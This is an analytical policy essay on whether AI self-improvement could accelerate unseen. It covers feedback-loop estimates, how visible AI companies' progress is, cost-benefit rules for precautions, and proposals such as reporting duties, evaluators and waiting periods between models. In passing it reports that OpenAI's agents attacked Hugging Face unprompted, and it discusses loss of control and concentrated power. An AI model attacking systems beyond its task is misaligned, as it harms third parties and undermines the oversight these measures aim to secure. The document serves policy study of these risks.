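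Programming is an exception because the code people have posted online is the work itself. For most other jobs, the internet contains descriptions and advice, but no record of anyone doing the work. Learning more from each example doesn't help if there are no relevant examples. Reed compares training on such text to training a chess program on commentary instead of games.

Reed gives two reasons why simulation might not replace the missing practice. First, a company's AI researchers would struggle to tell whether the simulated skill was real. Even in programming, software maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automated graders accept on SWE-bench, a widely used test. Second, some information doesn't exist until people act. Nobody can simulate exactly what customers will buy, because their preferences become known only when they choose.

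Another objection is that AI might learn new jobs so quickly after deployment that it wouldn't need to practise them beforehand. Reed doubts that researchers could develop such a learning method without a wide range of real problems to test it on.

If Reed is right, general superintelligence would arrive more slowly and more publicly, through many deployments in ordinary businesses. Reed concludes that policymakers' attention to internal deployment may be misplaced. That conclusion goes too far, because AI research is largely programming and experiments with measurable results, and a frontier developer has plenty of both.

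*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* makes the same point formally by separating narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad ones, which raise economic output. Only narrow capabilities appear in the condition for self-sustaining growth in algorithmic efficiency. The loop could therefore continue without AI becoming much better at running a business or negotiating a treaty. Outsiders might see breakthroughs in mathematics and programming alongside slow progress elsewhere.

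A narrow loop could still be dangerous. Breaking into computers is another skill that AI systems can practise and check inside a data centre, and OpenAI had to plan for critical cyber capabilities in August 2026. Narrow progress could also lead to broad progress if it produced a system that learned from very few examples and kept learning after deployment. Reed's argument would then fail, because the system could learn the missing skills while in use.

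The argument that the loop would stay visible is weaker than the argument that it would stay slow. OpenAI and Anthropic already have huge numbers of users, and products that run on an older model can still bring in data about real tasks. Reed suggests that companies might take over whole industries to get the data they need, which everyone would notice. But that would happen after the research had been automated, so outsiders would learn about the loop from its results.

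### Whether the feedback sustained itself in 2026

Tom Cunningham of METR and the eight other economists who wrote *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* tried to calculate how strong the loop already was. They call an acceleration self-sustaining if AI could keep speeding up its own progress with no growth in outside inputs such as staff and training compute. In their model, this happens when:

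returns to research × gain in research effort per capability point × capability points per unit of software progress > 1

They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index. They set the returns to research at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs had both been roughly tripling every year. They estimate that one unit of software progress, a 2.7-fold rise in efficiency, adds about 6.5 points on the index. For the loop to sustain itself, each additional point must therefore raise research effort by at least 1/6.5, or about 15%.

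Their estimate of the actual gain starts in February 2025 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, when studies had not clearly shown that AI sped up engineering at all. Claude Opus 4.8 later scored 16 points higher. Anthropic's staff, in a survey about a different model, Claude Mythos Preview, reported a fourfold increase in productivity. Spread over 16 points, this gives:

4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09, or 9% per point

A gain of 15% per point would have required a roughly ninefold increase. The economists conclude that the loop was not yet self-sustaining but was getting stronger. One sign they cite is an Anthropic comparison in which Mythos Preview made better research decisions than human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for Claude models released in 2025.

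The conclusion depends heavily on uncertain inputs. The 9% is probably too high, because people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. In its May review of Anthropic's risk report, METR (2026) cited earlier research showing how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such surveys. The economists also note that research needs more than labour. If the true increase in productivity was twofold, the gain would be about 4% per point.

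But the 15% threshold may also be too high. If algorithmic efficiency rises tenfold a year, the best guess in the Epoch AI essay, and research inputs still triple, the returns to research are:

log 10 / log 3 ≈ 2.1

The threshold then falls to about 7%, which a 9% gain would exceed. The 9% is also an average over 16 points, so if early models helped little, the latest ones must have helped by more than that. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months, which suggests that the relationship was changing quickly. The calculation shows what companies need to measure, but it can't reliably determine whether the loop is above or below the threshold.

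A self-sustaining loop might also last only a short time. If two necessary algorithms use equal amounts of compute and AI can improve only one, overall efficiency can at most double. Some improvements also have a natural limit. For example, code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can get at most twice as fast. In *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, Cunningham and Shetty (2026) compare an AI agent optimising an algorithm to a robot helping to pick apples, to address the common observation that AI can now contribute to research by itself but mostly takes the low-hanging fruit. A loop that depended on these easier improvements would end when they ran out, unless more capable systems could reach the harder ones.

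In a July research note published by METR (2026), Cunningham and Whitfill wrote that they did not find the evidence for any particular bottleneck overwhelming and could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Whitfill had already looked hard for a bottleneck as a co-author of the study with the two conflicting estimates.

The futurist Ramez Naam estimates in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?* that the loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, while the economists' central figures imply only about 1.7 times. Naam still expects AI to progress very fast compared with other technologies, and acknowledges that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated it.

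*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, November 2026) uses data from OpenAI and Google on how their staff used AI. Benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a computer can mark as right or wrong, while real research is messier. At OpenAI, the length of real tasks that AI could complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly between June and October than benchmark-based forecasts had predicted. This is a good reason to distrust forecasts that only extend a benchmark trend. It is also relevant to METR's estimate for Anthropic, which mostly concerns well-specified tasks.

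It doesn't rule out that research was speeding up. A company can save a lot of time by giving AI many short tasks, even if the tasks aren't getting much longer. Naam also used little or no Anthropic data, because the company had published less detail than OpenAI. His findings and METR's are therefore about different companies and measure different things, so both could be right.

In November, METR considered limits on algorithms, data, and compute for training and experiments, and saw no clear bottleneck for Anthropic over the next 12 months. This is evidence against a slow loop. However, METR's confidence was low because its view of these limits had changed several times as it received more detailed information, according to a passage that thezvi quotes. The assessment also doesn't settle the argument about fixed hardware, since Anthropic could expect to have more chips in 12 months.

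If each new model helped only a little in developing the next, outsiders would have more time to respond, but the slower pace wouldn't tell them anything about the research. It would also stop being reassuring once each model sped up the research by more than the previous one had.

### Commercial pressure towards openness

Other reasons for optimism concern how AI companies do business. They bear mostly on visibility, and each depends on conditions that could change.

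| Reason | Would it slow the loop? | Would it expose the loop? | When it would stop holding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Need for revenue and capital | Yes, if research needs more chips | Partly, through accounts and fundraising | The company can pay for its existing chips from savings, older products or private investors |
| Competition | No, it probably speeds the loop up | Partly, through better products | An older model is good enough to stay ahead of rivals |
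| Duties of listed companies | Hardly | Yes, in general terms | The company is private, or its warnings are too vague to show a change |
| Leaks | No | Yes, but they rarely show the pace | Only a few people know the figures |
| Voluntary announcements | No | Yes, for the figures a company chooses | Publication would help rivals or trigger restrictions |

Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) puts the cost of developing a leading model in the billions of dollars and counts only five companies that have managed to spend that much. Revenue helps pay for this. Todd found that frontier companies' revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. A company that stopped selling its models would give up a lot of revenue that it could spend on chips.

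A software loop on existing chips would be easier to pay for, however. OpenAI's $40 billion funding round in March 2025 could have covered more than four years of research and training compute at the rate projected for that year. Costs have risen since, but a four-month loop would need much less money. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* also notes that developers' budgets come largely from investors rather than current revenue. Investors want evidence of progress, but a company can show it to them confidentially.

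Local opposition could slow companies that need more hardware. In the United States, it led to the cancellation of at least 20 data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Such opposition wouldn't stop a loop that runs on existing chips, and a company that couldn't build data centres might put more effort into software.

Competition pushes a company to release something better than its rivals' products, but that may be much weaker than its best model. Second Thoughts considers the race between OpenAI and Anthropic the most important in the industry, yet that race did not force Anthropic to release the three stronger models in METR's assessment.

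Even when a model is released, outsiders can't tell from using it what its developer can do with it. Peter Wildeford, quoted by thezvi, says that AI companies use their models with roughly 10,000 times as much compute as ordinary users. The figure is a rough estimate, but a customer testing one copy of a model could easily miss what thousands of copies achieve together on a research problem.

Stock market rules may do more. KSL reported that Anthropic's planned share sale could be the largest ever, so many investors and their lawyers would read its filings closely. The company's warning that it might soon meet its own definition of dramatic acceleration shows that such filings can contain useful information. But such a warning can stay accurate for months while the pace of research changes a great deal. American listed companies report every quarter and must promptly announce certain events,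 such as bankruptcy or a change of control, but faster research isn't one of them. Investors also mainly need to know how faster research would affect the business, while a regulator would need to know much more.

Leaks add to this pressure but, as the employees' warnings of 2024 and 2026 showed, they rarely reveal how fast research is going.

The best evidence that the loop may stay visible is that the leading companies have announced their own acceleration. According to McCandlish's statement in ETV Bharat, Anthropic began the process that led to METR's assessment earlier in the year because it expected progress to keep accelerating.

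Outsiders can also learn more from published figures than a company intended. In September 2026, OpenAI released a chart of how much its median researcher spent on AI agents each day. The programmer Simon Willison wrote on his blog that spending was close to zero in February, about $150 in June and roughly $600 by late August, with a steep rise starting in late July. Willison (2026) guessed that the rise began when staff got access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. If he was right, outsiders could date the arrival of an internal model from a spending chart, though only after the model was public.

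OpenAI went further in November by publishing how the perplexity of its models had improved over time during pretraining, according to thezvi's *AI #196*. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next piece of text, so lower is better. OpenAI asked other companies to publish the same figure and proposed using it to help pace AI development. The trend in perplexity comes much closer to showing the speed of progress than an automation share does.

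But the measure covers only pretraining, so it would miss improvements from reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and better use of agents. Companies also have little reason to withhold it as long as fast improvement has no consequences for them. If fast improvement required a company to slow down, the company would have a reason to stop publishing the measure, or to seek gains in parts of development it doesn't cover.

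## How to plan for an explosion that may go unseen

The evidence so far neither rules out a fast, hidden intelligence explosion nor shows that one is likely, so governments have to plan without knowing whether one will happen. They can put measures in place beforehand, or prepare measures that start only when a warning sign appears. A reporting duty or an evaluator inside a company costs money every year, even if no explosion comes. An agreed halt to training costs little until someone invokes it, but a hidden explosion might never trigger it.

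### When a standing measure pays

Suppose a standing measure costs *C* and would avert an expected loss of *L* if an explosion happened, and *p* is the probability of an explosion. The measure pays when:

p × L > C

If a precaution would avert a loss 20 times as large as the burden it imposes, it is worth taking when the probability of that loss is above 1/20, or 5%. Someone who thought it would avert a loss only 5 times as large would need a probability above 20%.

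Five per cent is a fairly low threshold. Forethought gives roughly a 50% chance that the software loop is strong enough to keep accelerating once AI does all the research, leaving aside human obstacles such as regulation and conflict. A planner should use a lower figure, because those obstacles exist and full automation may not arrive while the measure is in force. But even a fifth of Forethought's estimate is 10%, twice the threshold. People who accept that number can still disagree about *L*, since nobody knows how much good a reporting duty would do in an explosion.

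### What the rule leaves out

The rule compares a measure with doing nothing, when the real alternative is often to wait for more information. Take the ambiguous sign from the discussion of sabotage, which appears in 60% of explosions and 20% of other cases. Suppose the same measure would work equally well if a government adopted it only after seeing the sign, and would cost 1 only then. At a 10% probability of an explosion, the net benefits are:

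standing measure: 0.10 × 20 − 1 = 1.00

waiting for the sign: 0.10 × 0.60 × (20 − 1) − 0.90 × 0.20 = 0.96

The table varies how often the sign appears in time, and keeps false alarms at 20%.

| Plan | Net benefit at a 5% probability | At 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Standing measure | 0 | 1.00 |
| Wait, sign appears in time in 90% of explosions | 0.67 | 1.53 |
| Wait, sign appears in time in 60% | 0.38 | 0.96 |
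| Wait, sign appears in time in 20% | 0 | 0.20 |

Waiting for a sign is the better plan when the sign is reliable or an explosion is unlikely. It is a poor plan when the explosion is hidden, because the sign then appears no more often than it would by chance. If the probability of an explosion is 10%, raising the chance of a timely sign from 20% to 90% would increase the net benefit of the best plan from 1.00 to 1.53, so that improvement is worth up to 0.53. This is a good argument for reporting duties, even though a report averts no loss by itself. However, Toner and colleagues warn that new data may not settle whether an explosion is coming, which they think justifies preparing now.

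The measure itself may also do harm. If it costs 1 and does another 1 of damage, the required probability doubles to 10%. For example, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark reviews a proposal for "radical optionality" in his newsletter, *Import AI 456* (Clark, 2026). Under the proposal, governments would start early to build up their options for regulating AI. One danger is that this could greatly expand emergency powers such as those in the Defense Production Act, which lets the American president direct private industry. Clark supports the proposal's recommendations and mentions a possible remedy, which is for governments to use only AI systems that follow the law.

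Risks can also be correlated. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes a century of technological progress within a few years, bringing new weapons, AI-enabled autocracies and other problems in rapid succession. If a different catastrophe would destroy the same value in half of all explosions, protection against theft saves 10 on average instead of 20, and the required probability doubles again. Safeguards can also fail together. Two independent safeguards that each fail half the time both fail in a quarter of cases, but if the same false company report causes both failures, both fail in half.

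### GovAI's case for preparing early

The GovAI paper *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* is written for policymakers, including heads of government. Chan and colleagues put visibility first among their recommendations. They want companies to report how much of their AI R&D is automated, how fast it is progressing, how they divide research spending, and whether they use AI in high-stakes research decisions. Auditors inside the companies would supervise them.

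They also want governments to develop ways to steer or restrain an explosion. These include safety requirements for continuing development, a limit on how fast capabilities grow, and the option to shut down high-stakes experiments. Companies would do AI research in secure environments, for example on networks with no outside connection. Governments would share information about incidents, clarify how deterrence would apply, and develop ways to verify an international agreement before they need one.

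The remaining recommendations prepare society for the effects of an intelligence explosion. AI systems should follow the law, and citizens, civil society and the branches of government should be able to detect and contest unlawful uses of AI. Governments should have emergency plans for major cyberattacks, biological threats, disruption to jobs, geopolitical instability and loss of control over AI.

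These recommendations need very different amounts of evidence. A government can write an emergency plan without knowing how fast any company's research is going, but enforcing a speed limit requires a trusted measure of speed. Chan and colleagues are therefore right to start with visibility. Some of their other measures could still work without it, which matters because companies may resist or evade reporting.

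### Two requests to pace development

In July 2026, employees of frontier companies published the open letter "Pacing the Frontier". Fortune (2026) reports that more than 1,200 people signed it, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The full text appears in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. The signatories asked the American government to back international work on tools that would make it possible to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

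People can develop those tools without any sign of an explosion, but to use them, someone would have to notice the acceleration in time and persuade competing companies and countries to respond. The letter doesn't specify what evidence would be enough. One signatory, Jason Wolfe of OpenAI, suggested starting with more domestic transparency about training, internal deployment and the pace of progress. Without that transparency, nobody would know when to use the tools, even if they were ready.

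People more worried than the letter's signatories also criticized it. Nate Soares of MIRI doubted that security measures and oversight would do much once AI was improving itself in earnest. In terms of the rule, he thinks they would avert little of the loss.

Fist, Khan and colleagues at the Institute for Progress take the opposite approach to the letter. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, they find empirical support for rapid progress towards automated research, but consider it less clear how much this would speed up capabilities. They therefore look for "low-regret" policies, which a government would have little reason to regret if the explosion never came. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026) sets out this approach at length.

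In September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, arguing that companies should already be slowing the growth of capabilities because he thought the warning signs had appeared. AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. In July, OpenAI's agents had also attacked the AI platform Hugging Face without being asked to. He thought an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk.

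Amodei's plan has three steps: embedded evaluators, limits on pace that companies in democratic countries agree to, and coordination with authoritarian governments where possible. He calls the evaluators the key to verifying any commitment to pacing. Outsiders had to take his word for the acceleration until METR published its assessment of Anthropic in November.

### A waiting period between models

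In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) proposed legislation that includes a speed limit on self-improvement. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, a company that trained a much more capable model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to advance the next frontier models, except for safety work. A qualified agency could extend the wait.

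A waiting period for new models is especially relevant to a hidden explosion because it would apply even if nobody noticed that research was speeding up. If each new model had to help build the next, a 90-day wait would allow at most four generations a year. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that Anthropic is testing a 14-day version. That would allow up to 26 generations a year.

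The limit has gaps because it restricts the number of generations but not how much each one improves, and the previous model could keep doing research during the wait. A company might also divide a large advance into steps that each seemed too small to count. Evaluators would have to check what the new model was doing, since safety research and capability research often use the same methods. thezvi says in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that companies have let evaluators in but not given them the full employee-like access they promised, partly to protect intellectual property.

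Anthropic also postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Mynavi News reports that smaller-scale internal research continued, so the delay didn't stop work that could make later training runs more efficient.

Amodei still opposes a full pause. He thinks it would be infeasible and undesirable because authoritarian states might get ahead, AI has great benefits, and companies can build it safely. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want much stricter limits and have a bill to ban AI too powerful for people to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026).

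### The case against slowing down

President Trump mainly argues that the United States is ahead of China and would give up its advantage by slowing down. Mint's *Trump vows to never stifle AI as he gathers with tech executives* reports his view that the race has no second place. He prefers that companies regulate themselves, backed by the Department of Justice and the FBI. In Yeni Şafak's *Trump rejects AI slowdown, says 'whoever wins AI wins'*, he accepts that authorities "can put guardrails" on technology, but says people are exaggerating risks that may never materialise.

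David Sacks, Trump's former adviser on AI, suspects regulatory capture, in which established companies seek rules that keep out newer rivals. In The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, he adds that a company frightened by its own models can slow down without anyone's permission. Anthropic's six-week delay partly supports this point, but a company that slows down alone cannot make its competitors do the same.

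Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wants the United States to develop AI "as fast as we can, irrespective of anybody else", though he also says that Nvidia would never ship an unsafe product (The Free Press Journal, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang Rejects AI Slowdown*). In August he had said that companies should pace themselves if they felt out of control. By September he put the risk of AI ending the world by 2030 at zero (Dina, 2026, *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*).

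Huang considers predictions of disaster unscientific and points to earlier forecasts that failed, such as one that AI would replace radiologists within five years. He also cites a forecast that AI would soon write 90% of code, but Anthropic passed that level by November, so the forecast came true late at one company. Still, he has a point that alarming forecasts about AI have a mixed record, and a planner should not accept a high probability just because researchers at a famous company state it.

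Huang's technical argument is more relevant to a software loop. He describes recursive self-improvement as a set of ordinary engineering methods, including reinforcement learning and synthetic data. According to the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, he reasons that a company can use these methods internally but has to evaluate and test a product before releasing it. Such testing is a sensible defence against defective products, but it offers little protection against a hidden explosion, in which several generations of models could improve one another before the company released any.

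The worry about China is the best of these objections, because a slowdown might cause the harm it describes. If including the risk of losing the lead raised the harm of a slowdown from 1 to 5, slowing down would be worthwhile only if it had more than a 25% chance of averting the same loss of 20. But the objection applies much less to confidential reports or emergency planning, which hardly slow research. Someone could agree with Trump about the race and still want the government to know how fast its own companies were moving.

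### Measures for three cases

The best measures depend on whether an explosion is hidden and fast, visible and fast, or slow.

| Measure | Hidden and fast | Visible and fast | Slow | If no explosion comes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports on automation and pace | Help if companies report honestly | Help | Help | Modest cost |
| Evaluators who may report to a government | Help | Help | Help | Modest cost |
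| Security against model theft | Helps | Helps | Helps | Useful anyway |
| Plans for cyberattacks, pandemics and job losses | Help | Help | Help | Mostly useful anyway |
| AI that follows the law | Helps | Helps | Helps | Useful anyway |
| Waiting period between models | Helps if evaluators can check it | Helps | Hardly needed | Harmful if it delays useful products |
| Tools to verify an international slowdown | Little help without reports | Help if ready | Help | Partly wasted |
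| Emergency power to stop training | Little help, since officials may not know when to use it | Helps | Rarely needed | Harmful if a government abuses it |
| Tracking chip purchases | No help | Little help | Helps | Useful for export controls |
| Slowing all development now | Helps if everyone complies | Helps | Probably too costly | Harmful through lost benefits |

The first five measures help in all three cases, and governments can justify them without settling the argument about returns to research. Reports and evaluators also make the more drastic measures work better. For example, an emergency power is almost useless if the explosion is hidden from the officials who hold it, but it becomes valuable once an evaluator can warn them.

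Tracking chips looks much more useful if the explosion is gradual. Forethought considers a scenario in which better software and chip designs aren't enough to accelerate progress, and the explosion comes later as AI and robots build more chips and factories. That would involve many suppliers and a lot of visible construction, so existing compute governance methods would suit it well. It would be a mistake to abandon those methods just because a software loop could evade them.

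The waiting period is harder to judge because it could be one of the most effective measures in a fast, hidden explosion but would delay useful work if AI progress stayed ordinary. Keeping the wait short, applying it only to the largest advances, and letting an agency extend it would limit the harm from being wrong.

### Why concentrated power changes the priorities

Forethought argues that the owners of existing chips and algorithms would control a software explosion. If the leader pulled very far ahead, power could end up with one country or even one company, most likely in the United States. Explosions that also relied on better chips or new factories would spread power more widely.

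A small lead can grow quickly. Suppose a company is three months ahead of its rival when its research speeds up tenfold, while the rival's pace stays the same. Over the next six months, the company makes as much progress as it would have made in 60 months at the old pace, and the rival makes six months' progress, so the lead grows from three months to 57. Chan and colleagues warn that such a lead could erode checks and balances between states, between companies, and among the branches of a government.

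The lead might not last. In another of Forethought's scenarios, software efficiency improves rapidly by about a thousandfold and then slows, which would give others time to catch up. A company would also need to turn better AI into money, political influence or force, and outsiders might notice, though possibly too late to take the advantage away.

Waiting for a sign is more dangerous because control over the leader could be lost permanently, and a later correction might not work. This risk favours measures that are in place before any sign appears. It also gives governments a reason to apply the strictest duties to the companies furthest ahead, which would partly address Sacks's concern about newer rivals.

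Trump shares the premise that a lead in AI could be decisive, and concludes that the United States should go faster. But an American company could gain that lead without the government knowing how far ahead it was. The government could also misuse the lead if it took over the company's systems. Reports should therefore reach more than one public body, such as a regulator and a committee of Congress, and courts should be able to review any emergency order. Otherwise, measures meant to restrain a powerful company could give the same unchecked power to whoever ran the government.
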